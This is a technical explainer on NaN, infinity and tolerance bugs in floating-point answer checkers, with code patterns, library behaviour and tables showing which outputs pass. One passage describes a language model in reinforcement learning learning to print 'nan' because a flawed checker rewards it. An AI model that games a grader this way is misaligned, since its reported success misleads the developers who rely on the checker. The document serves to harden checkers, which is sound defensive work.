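# NaN, infinity and tolerance exploits in floating-point answer checkers

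## How a checker compares numeric answers

A floating-point answer checker is a program that reads a number from another program's output and decides whether the number is close enough to a correct one. Contest setters also call it a special judge or an output validator. Programming contests and online judges run checkers on contestants' submissions, and AI developers run them on programs that language models write. The checker compares the number it reads, called the submitted value, with an expected answer that the problem setters computed beforehand and stored. The largest error it allows is the tolerance, usually written eps.

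A checker can fail a correct output (a false reject) or pass a wrong one (a false accept). Careless code can falsely accept special values such as NaN ("not a number") and infinity, as well as ordinary finite values that are plainly wrong.

These exploits are possible because a checker can't reliably compare real numbers character by character, as it can words or integers. Two correct programs often print different text for the same real-number answer, partly because of rounding. A 64-bit float, the usual format for such work, holds 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, and nearly every operation rounds its result to fit. The order of operations therefore matters. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. The same source file can also produce different results, because C and C++ compilers may keep intermediate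 values at a higher precision, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

The other reason is that programs can print the same number in different ways. The jury of NWERC, a regional contest for university teams in north-western Europe, tells contestants that they may write 17 as 17.000000, 0.17e2 or 17. According to *Module java.base*, the reference documentation for Java's core classes, Java switches to scientific notation at ten million, so a program that prints the float 12345678 outputs 1.2345678E7. A C program using the common `%f` format prints 12345678.000000, so a text comparison would have to reject one of the two.

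### From printed text to a verdict

So the checker compares values instead. Suppose the expected answer is 0.005, the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, and a submission prints 0.0050004. A typical checker then goes through these steps:

1. It splits the output at spaces and line breaks and takes the next token, here the nine characters 0.0050004.
2. It passes the token to a parsing routine, which returns the nearest 64-bit float.
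3. It subtracts the expected answer and drops the sign, which leaves an error of about 4·10⁻⁷.
4. It compares that error with eps. Here the error is smaller.
5. It passes the token and moves on to the next one, or returns a verdict if none remain.

A real judge repeats this comparison across several input files. NWERC runs every submission on the files in a fixed order and reports the error from the first one it fails. This repetition protects against guessing, because a program that always prints 3 passes a sound checker only if 3 is close enough to the expected answer in every file. The special values are more dangerous than a lucky guess because a flawed checker can accept them whatever the expected answer is.

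### Absolute and relative error

Write *a* for the submitted value and *b* for the expected answer. The two usual measures of error are

absolute error = |*a* − *b*|

relative error = |*a* − *b*| / |*b*|

Absolute and relative error each work badly for some expected answers. If the expected answer is 10¹² and the absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁶, only the exact stored float can pass, because neighbouring 64-bit floats of that size lie about 0.00012 apart. A correct program that rounded differently in the last place fails. Relative error works badly when the expected answer is 0. The formula divides by zero, and if the checker multiplies instead (error at most eps times |*b*|), only an exact zero passes. A program that computes the sine of π would fail this check, because the stored π is rounded and the result is roughly 1.2·10⁻¹⁶.

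Contest setters therefore tend to ask for an "absolute or relative error" of at most eps. The submitted value passes if either measure is within the tolerance, which comes to the same thing as

|*a* − *b*| ≤ eps · max(1, |*b*|)

The absolute margin sets the limit for expected answers with a magnitude below 1, and the relative margin sets it for those above 1. NWERC states the rule as "the largest of the two applies" and gives two examples with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If the correct answer is 0.005, the jury accepts anything between 0.004999 and 0.005001, because the absolute margin is 10⁻⁶ and the relative margin is only 5·10⁻⁹. If the correct answer is 5000, the jury accepts anything between 4999.995 and 5000.005, because the relative margin is 0.005 and the absolute margin is still 10⁻⁶.

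The ends of these ranges are slightly imprecise in practice. Neither 0.005 nor 0.004999 has an exact binary form, so the difference a checker computes between them may be slightly above or below 10⁻⁶. This hardly matters to a contestant whose program is accurate to ten digits. The errors that matter here are much larger, and most involve values whose distance from the expected answer has no ordinary meaning.

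### NaN and infinity

Nearly all current hardware follows IEEE 754, a standard for floating-point arithmetic published in 1985 and last revised in 2019. Each of its formats includes positive infinity, negative infinity, and NaN as well as finite values. The designers wanted every operation to have a defined result, so that a long calculation would not halt at the first impossible step.

Infinity appears when a result is too large for the format. The largest finite 64-bit float is about 1.8·10³⁰⁸, so multiplying 10²⁰⁰ by itself overflows to infinity. Dividing a nonzero number by zero also gives an infinity, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. NaN stands for results that have no sensible value, such as 0/0, infinity minus infinity, infinity times zero, and the square root or logarithm of a negative number.

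A program can produce NaN by accident. Suppose it computes the cosine of an angle as a ratio of lengths, then takes the inverse cosine to find the angle. If the true ratio is 1, rounding can give 1.0000000000000002, and the inverse cosine of any number above 1 is NaN. In C, C++ or Java, the program continues and prints NaN. In Python, `math.acos` raises an exception and the program stops, so how often a judge receives accidental NaNs depends partly on which languages people submit in.

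Operations on NaN usually give NaN, including addition, subtraction, division and taking the absolute value. There are exceptions (NaN to the power 0 is 1), but a checker's error formula contains none of them. If the submitted value is NaN, the absolute and relative errors are both NaN, and step 4 compares NaN with eps.

An ordinary number is less than, equal to or greater than another. IEEE 754 adds a fourth relation, unordered, which holds whenever at least one of the two values is NaN. For an unordered pair, the tests <, ≤, >, ≥ and = are all false, even when both values are NaN, and only ≠ is true. Programmers have long used *x* ≠ *x* to detect NaN, because it is true for no other value. If the error is NaN, "the error is not greater than eps" is true but "the error is at most eps" is false, so the verdict depends on which test the checker's author wrote.

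Unlike NaN, positive infinity equals itself. It is also greater than every finite value, and subtracting a finite expected answer from it leaves infinity.

These rules govern the comparison operators, but a language may also have library functions that follow different rules, as Java does. According to Oracle's *public final class Double extends Number implements Comparable&lt;Double&gt;*, the reference page for Java's 64-bit floating-point type, `Double.NaN==Double.NaN` is false, but the `equals` method returns true for two objects that both hold NaN. The `compare` method ranks NaN above every other value, including positive infinity. If a Java checker calls `compare` to test whether the error exceeds eps, a NaN error therefore counts as exceeding it, although the > operator returns false for the same two values.

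### Which words parse as special values

A submission's output is text, so NaN can reach the comparison only if the parsing routine in step 2 produces it. Many parsing routines do this by design, because a program that saves its results to a file should be able to read them back, and some of those results may be NaN or infinite.

The standard C routine for converting text to a floating-point number is `strtod`. According to its Linux manual page, *strtod(3)*, it accepts "INF" or "INFINITY" and "NAN", ignoring case, with an optional sign in front. NAN may also be followed by a string in parentheses. Plauger (2000), in *strtod, strtof and strtold expected form of the subject sequence*, asked the C committee to clarify that an implementation may recognise both forms of each word. `strtod` also returns an infinity for a numeral too large for the format, such as 1e999, so a checker that rejects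 only the words can still end up with an infinity.

Python borrowed the behaviour from C, and for years the result of converting the text "nan" depended on the underlying C library. Python 2.6 made "inf" and "nan" work on every platform, according to Dickinson's *float('infinity') should be valid* (2008), which proposed accepting "infinity" too, on the grounds that both the C99 standard and IEEE 754 call for it. The official documentation of `float()` already allowed "nan" and "inf" with an optional sign before Python's *r86648* (2010) updated it. The updated entry, in a copy hosted by the software company Nexedi, permits "nan", "inf" and "infinity" in any mixture of capitals.

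Java is stricter about spelling. Under the grammar in *Module java.base*, `Double.parseDouble` accepts NaN and infinity only as "NaN" and "Infinity", with an optional sign, and throws a `NumberFormatException` for other spellings. Java also prints the values this way, so a Java checker can parse a NaN from a Java submission but throws an exception on the lower-case "nan" from a C or Python submission. The contestant then sees "wrong answer" or the judge crashes, depending on whether the checker's author handled the exception.

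C++ programs can parse numbers with `strtod`, inherited from C, but many read them through a stream with the `>>` operator, and the two accept different strings. Clow (2014), in *Inconsistency in parsing floating point numbers*, reported the mismatch to the standards committee and listed strings that `strtod` parses and streams do not, including "inf", "nan" and "infinity". Under WG21's *Text processing library*, a chapter of the committee's draft standard, a stream first collects only characters from a fixed list, then converts them by the rules of `strtod`. The list contains the digits, the letters a to f, p and x, and the signs, but not "n" or "i", so the stream stops at the first letter of "nan" or "inf" with nothing to convert. In response to Clow's report, the committee made streams accept hexadecimal numbers but deliberately left out the special values because the parenthesised form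 of NaN is complex.

Libraries have not always followed the standard. Until May 2024, the streams of libc++, the C++ library of the LLVM compiler project, accepted the letters "n" and "i" when reading numbers. Jiang and de Wever (2024) removed them in *LWG2381*, and their edits to the test suite show that reading "nan" used to succeed and give NaN, but now fails and stores 0.0. The fix arrived with LLVM 19 but did not reach programs built to run on older Apple systems, because those programs use the library already installed there. The same checker source may therefore read "nan" as NaN on one machine and reject it on another, so testing a checker on a laptop does not necessarily show how it will behave on the judging server.

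| Token | C `strtod` | C++ stream (standard) | Java `parseDouble` | Python `float()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nan | NaN | fails, stores 0 | exception | NaN |
| NaN | NaN | fails, stores 0 | NaN | NaN |
| inf | infinity | fails, stores 0 | exception | infinity |
| Infinity | infinity | fails, stores 0 | infinity | infinity |
| hello | returns 0 | fails, stores 0 | exception | exception |

The zeros in the table are a separate risk. After a failed read, a C++ stream sets an error flag, and `strtod` leaves a pointer at the start of the text to show that it converted nothing. If the checker doesn't test the flag or pointer, it continues with a submitted value of 0. Any unreadable word then counts as correct wherever the expected answer is 0 or within eps of it.

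### What a false accept costs

In a contest, a false accept credits a team with a problem it did not solve and may move it above a team that did. False accepts are also hard to notice. The jury can investigate a false reject when the team complains, but a team has little reason to question a false accept, and its rivals never see the output.

The damage from wrongly accepting "nan" can build up when the checker's verdict serves as a reward in training a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, the checker grades it, and training makes whatever passed more likely. The first accepted "nan" may be an accident, caused by a division by zero in an honest attempt. But it earns the same reward as a correct solution, so further training can make the model produce "nan" more often. A training run may also submit far more programs to the checker than a contest would, so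 a flaw that no contestant triggers has many more chances to show up.

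## Why NaN passes a test that only rejects large errors

Suppose the expected answer is 2, the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, and a submission prints "nan". If the parser accepts "nan", the error is NaN, and the verdict depends on how the checker compares the error with the tolerance.

One way is a rejecting test, which fails the output if the error exceeds eps and passes everything else. In C or C++, with `err` for the error and two functions that end the run with a verdict, it looks like this:

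```
if (err > eps) reject();
accept();
```

NaN > 10⁻⁶ is false, so the program skips `reject()`, moves to the next line and accepts the output.

An accepting test passes the output only if the error is at most eps and fails everything else:

```
if (err <= eps) accept();
else reject();
```

NaN ≤ 10⁻⁶ is false too, but here a false result leads to the `else` branch, and the checker rejects the output.

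An author who prefers to put the rejection first can keep the safe comparison and negate it, so that the code rejects unless the error is at most eps:

```
if (!(err <= eps)) reject();
accept();
```

The comparison in the inner brackets is false, the exclamation mark (C's "not") turns it into true, and the checker rejects the output.

All three versions give the same verdict on every finite value, because an ordinary error is either at most eps or greater than eps. For a NaN error, both comparisons are false. According to the *Expressions* chapter of the Python documentation, `x > y` and `not x <= y` should agree for types with a total ordering, in which any two values can be ranked, and NaN is an example of a value that breaks such rules.

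A setter can't find the fault by trying wrong numbers, because the test that rejects large errors and the test that accepts small ones both fail 3, −2 and 10⁹. Their results differ only for NaN.

Every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN gets whatever verdict the code gives when its comparison is false. *Python IEEE 754 floating point support*, a file of Python's own tests in the Chromium browser project's copy of the Python source code, defines a helper called `equal` that returns `abs(x - y) < EPS`. A checker that passes an output only when `equal` returns true rejects NaN. If the helper were instead called `different` and returned `abs(x - y) > EPS`, a checker that passed the output when it returned false would accept NaN. Adding a relative tolerance doesn't help, because both comparisons in "reject if the absolute error exceeds eps and the relative error exceeds eps" are false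 for NaN. A checker that rejects if the submitted value ≠ the expected answer does reject NaN, because ≠ is the only comparison operator that is true for NaN.

A rejecting test is nonetheless a natural thing to write. A checker with a thousand numbers to compare can stop at the first bad one, and can accept only after it has seen them all, so the body of its loop needs a condition for rejection. The negated form fits the same place, but it looks like a clumsy way to write `err > eps`, and a colleague who tidies it up brings the fault back. A comment beside the line, or an explicit NaN test before it, makes that less likely. (Some compiler settings can remove explicit NaN tests, too.)

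### Range checks

Some checkers test whether a value lies between two limits, *lo* and *hi*. A tolerance rule can also be written this way. For example, if the expected answer is 2, *lo* might be 1.999999 and *hi* 2.000001. A checker that rejects *x* if it is below *lo* or above *hi* will accept NaN, because NaN < 1.999999 and NaN > 2.000001 are both false.

The safe version again tests for acceptable values and rejects the rest. In Python, the author can write this as a chained comparison, `if not (lo <= x <= hi)`. The Python documentation defines the chain as `lo <= x and x <= hi`, with `x` evaluated only once. If `x` is NaN, the first half is false, so the whole chain is false and `not` turns that into a rejection. In C and C++ the author has to write out both halves, because `lo <= x <= hi` compiles but compares the result of the first comparison, 0 or 1, with `hi`.

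Range checks matter most in problems with many correct answers, where the checker tests conditions instead of comparing against a single number. For example, the answer might be four probabilities that add up to 1. The checker rejects if any of them is below 0 or above 1, then adds them and rejects if the sum differs from 1 by more than eps. A submission prints "nan 1 1 1". The NaN passes the range check, and so does each 1. The sum is NaN, and so is its distance from 1, so the last test passes as well. One NaN therefore disables the sum test for the whole line, even though the other three numbers add up to 3 and the checker would have caught that without the NaN.

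A NaN can even pass checks that no real answer could pass. If a problem asks for points in a unit square that are all at least a distance *d* apart, a checker might reject any point outside the square and any pair closer than *d*. Points whose coordinates are all NaN pass both tests, even if *d* is so large that no valid arrangement exists.

### Losing a NaN in a running maximum

An accepting test protects the checker only if the NaN reaches it. When an output contains several numbers, the author may first find the largest error and compare only that one with eps. In C++:

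```
double worst = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    worst = std::max(worst, std::fabs(a[i] - b[i]));
if (worst <= eps) accept(); else reject();
```

The last line is a proper accepting test. But `std::max(x, y)` is usually equivalent to `(x < y) ? y : x`, which returns `y` if `x` is less than `y` and `x` otherwise. The *std::max* page on cppreference, a C++ reference site, gives this code as a possible implementation. *Clarify specification of std::min and std::max* (Schultke, 2023) reports that all standard libraries effectively share one implementation of `std::min`, `(y < x) ? y : x`, and proposes the matching code as the official definition of `std::max`.

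In the loop above, *x* is the worst error so far and *y* is the new error. When the new error is NaN, the function evaluates 0 < NaN, which is false, and returns 0. If every number in the output is NaN, `worst` is still 0 at the end. Because 0 is at most eps, the checker accepts the output as a perfect match.

Swapping the arguments to `std::max(err, worst)` would make no difference for ordinary numbers. With NaN it replaces one fault with another. Suppose the expected answers are 2, 5 and 7, and a submission prints "1000 nan 7":

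1. The first error is 998. The function evaluates 998 < 0, which is false, and returns its first argument, so `worst` becomes 998.
2. The second error is NaN. NaN < 998 is false, so `worst` becomes NaN.
3. The third error is 0. 0 < NaN is false, so `worst` becomes 0.

The checker accepts the output because the NaN overwrote the error of 998 and a later error then overwrote the NaN. With the swapped order, only the numbers after the last NaN count. The original order would have kept the 998, and the checker would have rejected the output. An output of only NaNs leaves `worst` at NaN, which the accepting test rejects, so a setter who tries "nan nan nan" will wrongly conclude that the checker is sound.

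C and C++ also have `fmax`, which works only on floating-point values and has a documented rule for NaN. The cppreference page *std::fmax, std::fmaxf, std::fmaxl* says that it treats a NaN as missing data and returns the other argument, so `fmax(NaN, -1)` is −1. It returns NaN only if both arguments are NaN. That never happens here because `worst` starts at 0, so `fmax` drops every NaN, whatever the argument order. This rule is useful for finding the highest of a set of temperature readings with gaps, but in a checker it means that an undefined answer is never compared with the tolerance.

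Older C code often defines its own `MAX(x, y)` macro as `(x > y) ? x : y`. The macro returns its second argument when either value is NaN, whereas `std::max` returns its first. Replacing `MAX(worst, err)` with `std::max(worst, err)` therefore changes which outputs the checker accepts, even though the calls look equivalent.

It is also debatable whether C++ promises any result. *Algorithms library*, a chapter of the draft C++20 standard, requires a type whose values `<` can order consistently. Two values are equivalent if neither is less than the other, and if *x* is equivalent to *y* and *y* to *z*, then *x* must be equivalent to *z*. NaN is equivalent to both 1 and 2 by this definition, but 1 is less than 2. Neri (2019), in *std::min, Cpp17LessThanComparable, doubles and NaN again*, described two ways to read the requirement. If it covers every value a `double` can hold, even `std::min(0.0,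 1.0)` is undefined, which nobody intends. If it covers only the values passed in, then `std::min(0.0, NaN)` is the undefined case, though Neri pointed out that the rule involves three values, so two can't break it.

Others in Neri's discussion disagreed about the remedy. Alberto Barbati wanted the standard to make the behavior explicitly undefined for NaN arguments, so that a library could return either argument or stop the program. Mathias Gaunard answered that the order of the arguments matters with floating-point numbers, as it does in the processor's instructions. Under either view, a checker's verdict shouldn't depend on what `std::max` does with a NaN.

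### Python's max and min

Python has the same problem. The *Built-in functions* page of the Python documentation specifies that `max` returns the first of several equally large items, but it has no rule for NaN, so the behaviour depends on the code. In Chromium's copy of the Python source, one routine implements both `max` and `min`. It stores the first item, then goes through the rest and replaces the stored item only if the new one is strictly greater (for `max`) or strictly less (for `min`).

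`max` keeps its first argument unless the second is greater, and any comparison `>` with NaN is false. When `err` is NaN, `max(worst, err)` therefore returns `worst`. `max(err, worst)` returns the NaN, but the next call with a finite error drops it. `std::max` in C++ gives the same results.

Python programmers are more likely to collect the errors in a list and call `max(errors)` once. If the first error is NaN, `max` returns NaN, because no number compares as greater than it, and a test that accepts only small errors rejects the output. A NaN later in the list never replaces the current maximum. If a submission gets its first number right, which is often the easiest, and prints "nan" for the rest, the errors are 0, NaN, NaN and so on, and `max` returns 0.

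Belopolsky (2011), in *Min/max not symmetric in presence of NaN*, reported as a Python bug that `min(nan, 5)` gives NaN but `min(5, nan)` gives 5. He thought either result could be defended, but hardly both, and suggested that an error might be better. Hettinger (2011), a core Python developer, called the report invalid because `min` and `max` guarantee nothing about values without a total ordering. Belopolsky then quoted William Kahan, the chief designer of IEEE 754, who wrote that `max(x, y)` should equal `max(y, x)`, and that almost no implementation satisfies this when `x` is NaN.

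Kahan saw good reasons to make the maximum of NaN and 5 equal to 5 in either order, though he noted that many would disagree. `fmax` works this way, but it would be a poor choice for a checker because it discards the NaN whichever argument comes first. Belopolsky suggested raising an error, which would at least stop the checker before it returned a verdict.

A change to Python seems unlikely. Sweeney (2021), answering a later report, wrote `min` as a simple loop to show how its result depends on order, and thought the behaviour would be very difficult to change. In *Minmax function alongside min and max*, a thread on the Python developers' forum, one participant opposed adding NaN handling to these functions and suggested a note in the documentation instead. The functions work on any type, and several types have their own NaN, so there may be no reliable way to recognise them all.

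Sorting the errors doesn't avoid this problem, because it relies on the same comparisons. Python's `sorted` leaves the list 998.0, NaN, 0.0 unchanged, since neither neighbouring pair looks out of order. A checker that takes the last item as the largest error therefore gets 0.

A running minimum can turn NaN distances into an infinite score. Suppose a checker scores a set of points in the unit square by the smallest distance between any two of them, where larger is better. It starts with `best` at infinity and calls `min(best, distance)` for each pair. If every distance is NaN, each call tests NaN < infinity, which is false, so `best` stays at infinity. The submission then scores higher than any real arrangement of points could.

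Sums and averages are safer than maximums, because adding a number to NaN gives NaN. If any error is NaN, the mean error is also NaN, and a test that accepts only small errors rejects it. A checker that uses the maximum error can test each error with `err <= eps` before combining it with the others, or reject any NaN as soon as it reads one.

### Scores limited to the range 0 to 1

Some checkers give partial credit instead of a pass or fail. A simple formula is 1 minus the error, clamped to the range from 0 to 1, which in Python is often written `max(0, min(1, 1 - err))`. An error of 0.3 earns 0.7, and an error of 5 earns 0.

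If the error is NaN, `1 - err` is NaN as well. `min(1, NaN)` stores the 1 and replaces it only if NaN < 1, which is false, so it returns 1. `max(0, 1)` is then also 1, so the NaN gets full marks, more than an answer that is off by a thousandth.

Swapping the arguments of `min` gives `max(0, min(1 - err, 1))`. This time `min` stores the NaN, and 1 < NaN is false, so it returns NaN. `max(0, NaN)` stores the 0, and NaN > 0 is false, so the score is 0. The original formula gives the same score as this one for every ordinary error, but it gives 1 for NaN.

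There are eight ways to write this cut-off with one `min` and one `max`, depending on which function is outside and the order of each function's arguments. When `err` is NaN, three of them give 1, three give 0 and two, including `max(min(1 - err, 1), 0)`, give NaN. A NaN score is also risky, because if a later line fails submissions that score below 0.5, that line is a rejecting test and the NaN passes it.

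In C++, `std::min` and `std::max` give the same results as Python for the same order of arguments. `std::clamp` returns the lower limit if the value is less than it, the upper limit if that limit is less than the value, and otherwise the value itself. Read literally, this definition returns NaN unchanged, but the standard's note, which Neri quoted, allows floating-point types only "if NaN is avoided". With `fmin` and `fmax`, the order of the arguments doesn't matter but the nesting does, since `fmax(0, fmin(1, NaN))` is 1 and `fmin(1, fmax(0, NaN))` is 0.

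A checker can avoid the problem by testing the error before calculating the score. In Python, `1 - err if err <= 1 else 0` gives the same scores as the formulas above for ordinary errors, and it gives 0 when `err` is NaN because `err <= 1` is then false.

The table below applies these patterns to three outputs. The expected answer is 2 for the output with one number, and 2 and 5 for the outputs with two. In the rows that use `worst`, it starts at 0 and the checker accepts the output if `worst <= eps`. The scores are averages over the numbers in the output.

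| Pattern | "nan" | "nan 5" | "2 nan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| reject if `err > eps` | pass | pass | pass |
| accept only if `err <= eps` | fail | fail | fail |
| reject unless `err <= eps` | fail | fail | fail |
| reject if `x < lo` or `x > hi` | pass | pass | pass |
| reject unless `lo <= x` and `x <= hi` | fail | fail | fail |
| `worst = max(worst, err)`, C++ `std::max` or Python | pass | pass | pass |
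| `worst = max(err, worst)`, C++ `std::max` or Python | fail | pass | fail |
| `worst = fmax(worst, err)`, either order | pass | pass | pass |
| Python `max(errors) <= eps` | fail | fail | pass |
| Python score `max(0, min(1, 1 - err))` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Python score `max(0, min(1 - err, 1))` | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### When the expected answer is NaN

The error is also NaN if the expected answer is NaN. Setters usually produce the expected answers by running their own program, the reference solution. If it has the same inverse-cosine rounding bug as a contestant's program, it can write "nan" into the answer file. Subtracting infinity from infinity also makes the error NaN.

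If the answer file contains NaN where a number should be, a test that only rejects large errors accepts any number there. If a submission prints 42, the error is 42 − NaN, which is NaN, and the checker passes it. Correct solutions pass too, so nobody has a reason to look at the file. A test that only accepts small errors fails every submission, including correct ones, but the setters are likely to discover this before the contest, when they run the reference solution against its own output.

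A setter who sees "nan" rejected against "nan" may fix the wrong thing by adding a rule that accepts the output if both values are NaN. The reference solution then passes, and so does a program with the same bug, but a correct program that prints the true angle still fails.

A checker can also treat two NaNs as equal without a special rule. To save time, some checkers compare the text first and compare the numbers only if the text differs. If both answers are "nan", the text matches, and the checker accepts the answer before doing any arithmetic. In Java, comparing two lists of `Double` objects also treats two NaNs as equal, because it uses the `equals` method.

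A setter who tests a Python checker on NaN can get the opposite verdict from the one the live checker gives. According to the Python documentation, the built-in containers usually treat an object as equal to itself and may skip the comparison. If the test puts the same NaN object in two lists, the lists therefore compare as equal. The live checker parses the submission and the answer file separately, which creates two NaN objects, and lists holding one each compare as unequal.

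A checker is sometimes right to accept NaN when the expected answer is also NaN. A test of a mathematical library may require the square root of −1 to be NaN, and some comparison routines offer an option for such cases. A contest problem seldom needs that option, because the problem setter can require a word such as "impossible" when no answer exists. If every expected answer should be a number, the checker can look for NaN as it reads the answer file and, if it finds one, stop with an error about the file, whatever the submission printed.

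## How infinities pass, and how they turn into NaN inside a checker

Suppose again that the expected answer is 2 and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, but the submission prints "inf". The absolute error is infinity minus 2, which is infinity and therefore greater than any finite tolerance. A checker that tests `err > eps` and one that tests `err <= eps` both reject the output. They also reject it if they multiply eps by the size of the expected answer, because the resulting tolerance, 2·10⁻⁶, is still finite.

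Infinity gets through when the submitted value helps to set its own tolerance.

### Tolerances that grow with the submitted value

Many comparison rules allow an error in proportion to the larger of the two numbers. With *a* for the submitted value and *b* for the expected answer, the rule is

|*a* − *b*| ≤ eps · max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

If *a* is infinite, both sides are infinite, because 10⁻⁶ times infinity is still infinity. Infinity equals itself, so "at most" is true and the checker accepts. A rejecting test also accepts, since infinity is not greater than infinity. Using only accepting tests, which stop NaN, therefore doesn't protect against infinity. The expected answer makes no difference, so a program that prints "inf" for every input passes every file.

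Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, the proposal behind Python's `math.isclose` function, compared four quantities that could scale the tolerance: one of the two values, the larger, the smaller, or their mean. The larger and the mean both let infinity through. The smaller doesn't, because the smaller of infinity and 2 is 2. Barker chose the larger and gave this formula for the function's result:

`abs(a-b) <= max(rel_tol * max(abs(a), abs(b)), abs_tol)`

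Taken literally, the formula makes infinity close to 2, but the real function returns false. In Einat's patch in *Implementation of isclose as per PEP 485* (2015), the function first returns true if the values are equal, then returns false if either is infinite, and only then does the arithmetic. According to a comment in the code, two infinities of opposite sign would otherwise have "an infinite relative tolerance". The patch also tests infinity against 1.0 and against 10³⁰⁸, and requires false both times.

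So a checker that calls `math.isclose` is safe from this exploit, but one whose author copied the formula into C++ is vulnerable. The documentation says just below the formula that infinities are close only to themselves, but someone who wants a one-line comparison can easily miss that this takes extra code.

Rewriting the rule |*a* − *b*| ≤ eps · |*a*| as |*a* − *b*| / |*a*| ≤ eps changes the result when *a* is infinite, because the quotient is then infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. The manual for Calc, the calculator in the Emacs text editor, explains that no single number would be right, since 17 times infinity is infinity just as 1 times infinity is. As with any NaN error, a test that accepts the output if the error is at most eps will fail it, and a test that rejects the output if the error is greater than eps will pass it.

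A checker that allows either absolute or relative error may compare the smaller of the two with eps. For an infinite *a*, the absolute error is infinity and the relative error, if the code divides by |*a*|, is NaN. In C++, `std::min(abs_err, rel_err)` then returns infinity, while `std::min(rel_err, abs_err)` returns NaN. A checker that rejects only when the result is greater than eps therefore rejects the output with the first order and accepts it with the second.

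### Swapped arguments

Some rules treat the two values differently. NumPy, the main Python library for numerical arrays, has its own `isclose(a, b)`, and its documentation gives the rule for finite values as

|*a* − *b*| ≤ atol + rtol · |*b*|

where atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances and *b* is the reference value. If a checker applies this formula with the expected answer as *b*, the limit is finite and infinity fails. If its author swaps the arguments, the submitted value becomes the reference, the limit is infinite, and infinity passes. The swap is an easy mistake, partly because libraries disagree about the order. JUnit, a widely used Java testing library, puts the expected value first.

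Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the mistake. Barker worked out that scaling by the larger value instead of the smaller changes the permitted error by about the larger value times the square of the tolerance. For an expected answer of 2 and a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the change is about 2·10⁻¹². A setter who tries 1.9, 2.1 and 10⁹ gets the same verdicts with either scaling.

NumPy's own function handles infinities separately. Smith (2016), in *inconsistency in np.isclose*, replied to a bug report from Andrew Nelson, who had got an array where he expected a single value. Nelson's call, `np.isclose(0, np.inf)`, returned false, although the bare formula gives true. Code that uses the formula alone is therefore at risk. Kington (2012), in *Floating point "close" function?*, posted a home-made version with a switch called `check_invalid`. By default, the function checks whether all the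 values are finite before using the formula. With the switch off, it skips that check, so it would treat 2 as close to infinity but not infinity as close to 2.

A checker's author may set rtol to 0 to get a purely absolute test. If the arguments are swapped and the output is infinite, the limit then includes zero times infinity, which makes it NaN. A test that accepts when the error is within the limit will reject the output, but a test that rejects when the error exceeds the limit will accept it.

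Positive and negative infinity usually get the same verdict because the rules take absolute values. The verdicts differ if the checker's author forgets to take one and compares *a* − *b* directly with eps. Negative infinity then passes, as does −100, because both are less than any tolerance.

The table gives the verdicts when the expected answer is 2 and the tolerances are positive. Rewriting a rule as a rejecting test doesn't change its verdicts if the rule doesn't divide.

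| Rule | +infinity | −infinity |
|---|---|---|
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| ≤ eps | fail | fail |
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| ≤ eps · max(1, \|*b*\|) | fail | fail |
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| ≤ eps · min(\|*a*\|, \|*b*\|) | fail | fail |
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| ≤ eps · max(\|*a*\|, \|*b*\|) | pass | pass |
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| ≤ eps · \|*a* + *b*\| / 2 | pass | pass |
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| ≤ atol + rtol · \|*b*\| | fail | fail |
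| the same with *a* and *b* swapped | pass | pass |
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| / \|*a*\| ≤ eps | fail | fail |
| reject if \|*a* − *b*\| / \|*a*\| > eps | pass | pass |
| accept if *a* − *b* ≤ eps (sign kept) | fail | pass |
| accept if \|*a* − *b*\| ≤ eps · max(*a*, *b*) (signs kept) | pass | fail |

### When the expected answer is infinite

A reference solution that divides by zero can write "inf" into the answer file. The usual contest rule scales eps by max(1, |*b*|), where *b* is the reference answer, so the error limit becomes infinite. The checker then accepts any finite number, such as 42, because the error is also infinite. If a submission prints "inf", which matches the reference, the error is infinity minus infinity, or NaN. A checker that accepts only when the error is less than or equal to the limit rejects this output, because that comparison is false for NaN.

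Comparing for equality first fixes half of this problem. In 2009 Dickinson answered a Python bug report by quoting the IEEE 754 rule that infinities of the same sign compare equal, and suggested a test that passes if the values are equal or their relative error is small. This test accepts "inf" when the expected answer is "inf", but it also accepts 42 if it scales its tolerance by the expected answer. The checker also has to reject any unequal pair that contains an infinity, as `math.isclose` does.

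Treating two infinities as equal suits some software. According to the page *Floating-Point Comparison*, CoinUtils, a utility library for optimisation programs, does so because programmers commonly use a very large finite number to stand for infinity, and two such numbers would compare equal. In a contest, an infinite expected answer is more often a bug in the reference solution, so the checker can treat it like a NaN in the answer file.

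### Numerals that overflow

A filter on the words "nan" and "inf" lets through the numeral 1e999, which contains only digits and the letter "e". Java's `Double.parseDouble`, Python's `float()` and C's `strtod` all turn it into infinity. Banning the letter "e" would reject legitimate programs that print small numbers in scientific notation, and a submission could still produce infinity by printing a 1 followed by 400 zeros.

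A limit on the exponent has similar gaps. The 400 zeros have no exponent, and a huge exponent doesn't always mean a huge number. *Defect Report #023*, a query to the C standards committee, concerned 0.0e99999. Under one reading of the standard, the result was zero, because zero times any power of ten is zero. Under another, it was an overflow, because the exponent was too large for the format.

C's `strtod` does report overflow. According to *strtod(3)*, it returns plus or minus `HUGE_VAL` and sets the error variable `errno` to `ERANGE`. Sourceware's *Error Reporting by Mathematical Functions*, part of the GNU C library's manual, explains that `HUGE_VAL` is infinity on machines that use IEEE 754. But `errno` is awkward for a checker to rely on. The program must set it to 0 before each call, or it may still hold an earlier error. `strtod` also sets `ERANGE` for numbers too close to zero, so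 a checker that fails every answer that sets `ERANGE` would reject 1e-400 when the expected answer is 0.

An overflow can also leave `errno` unset. A report on the mailing list of musl, a small C library, gives a hexadecimal numeral just above the largest finite value (Openwall, 2025). GNU's C library sets `errno` to `ERANGE` for it, but musl doesn't. musl's scanning routine first produces a value in a wider format, where it still fits, and `strtod` then rounds it to infinity without checking for overflow again. A checker that calls `isfinite` on the parsed value avoids all of these problems, because `isfinite` returns false for NaN and both infinities, however they arose.

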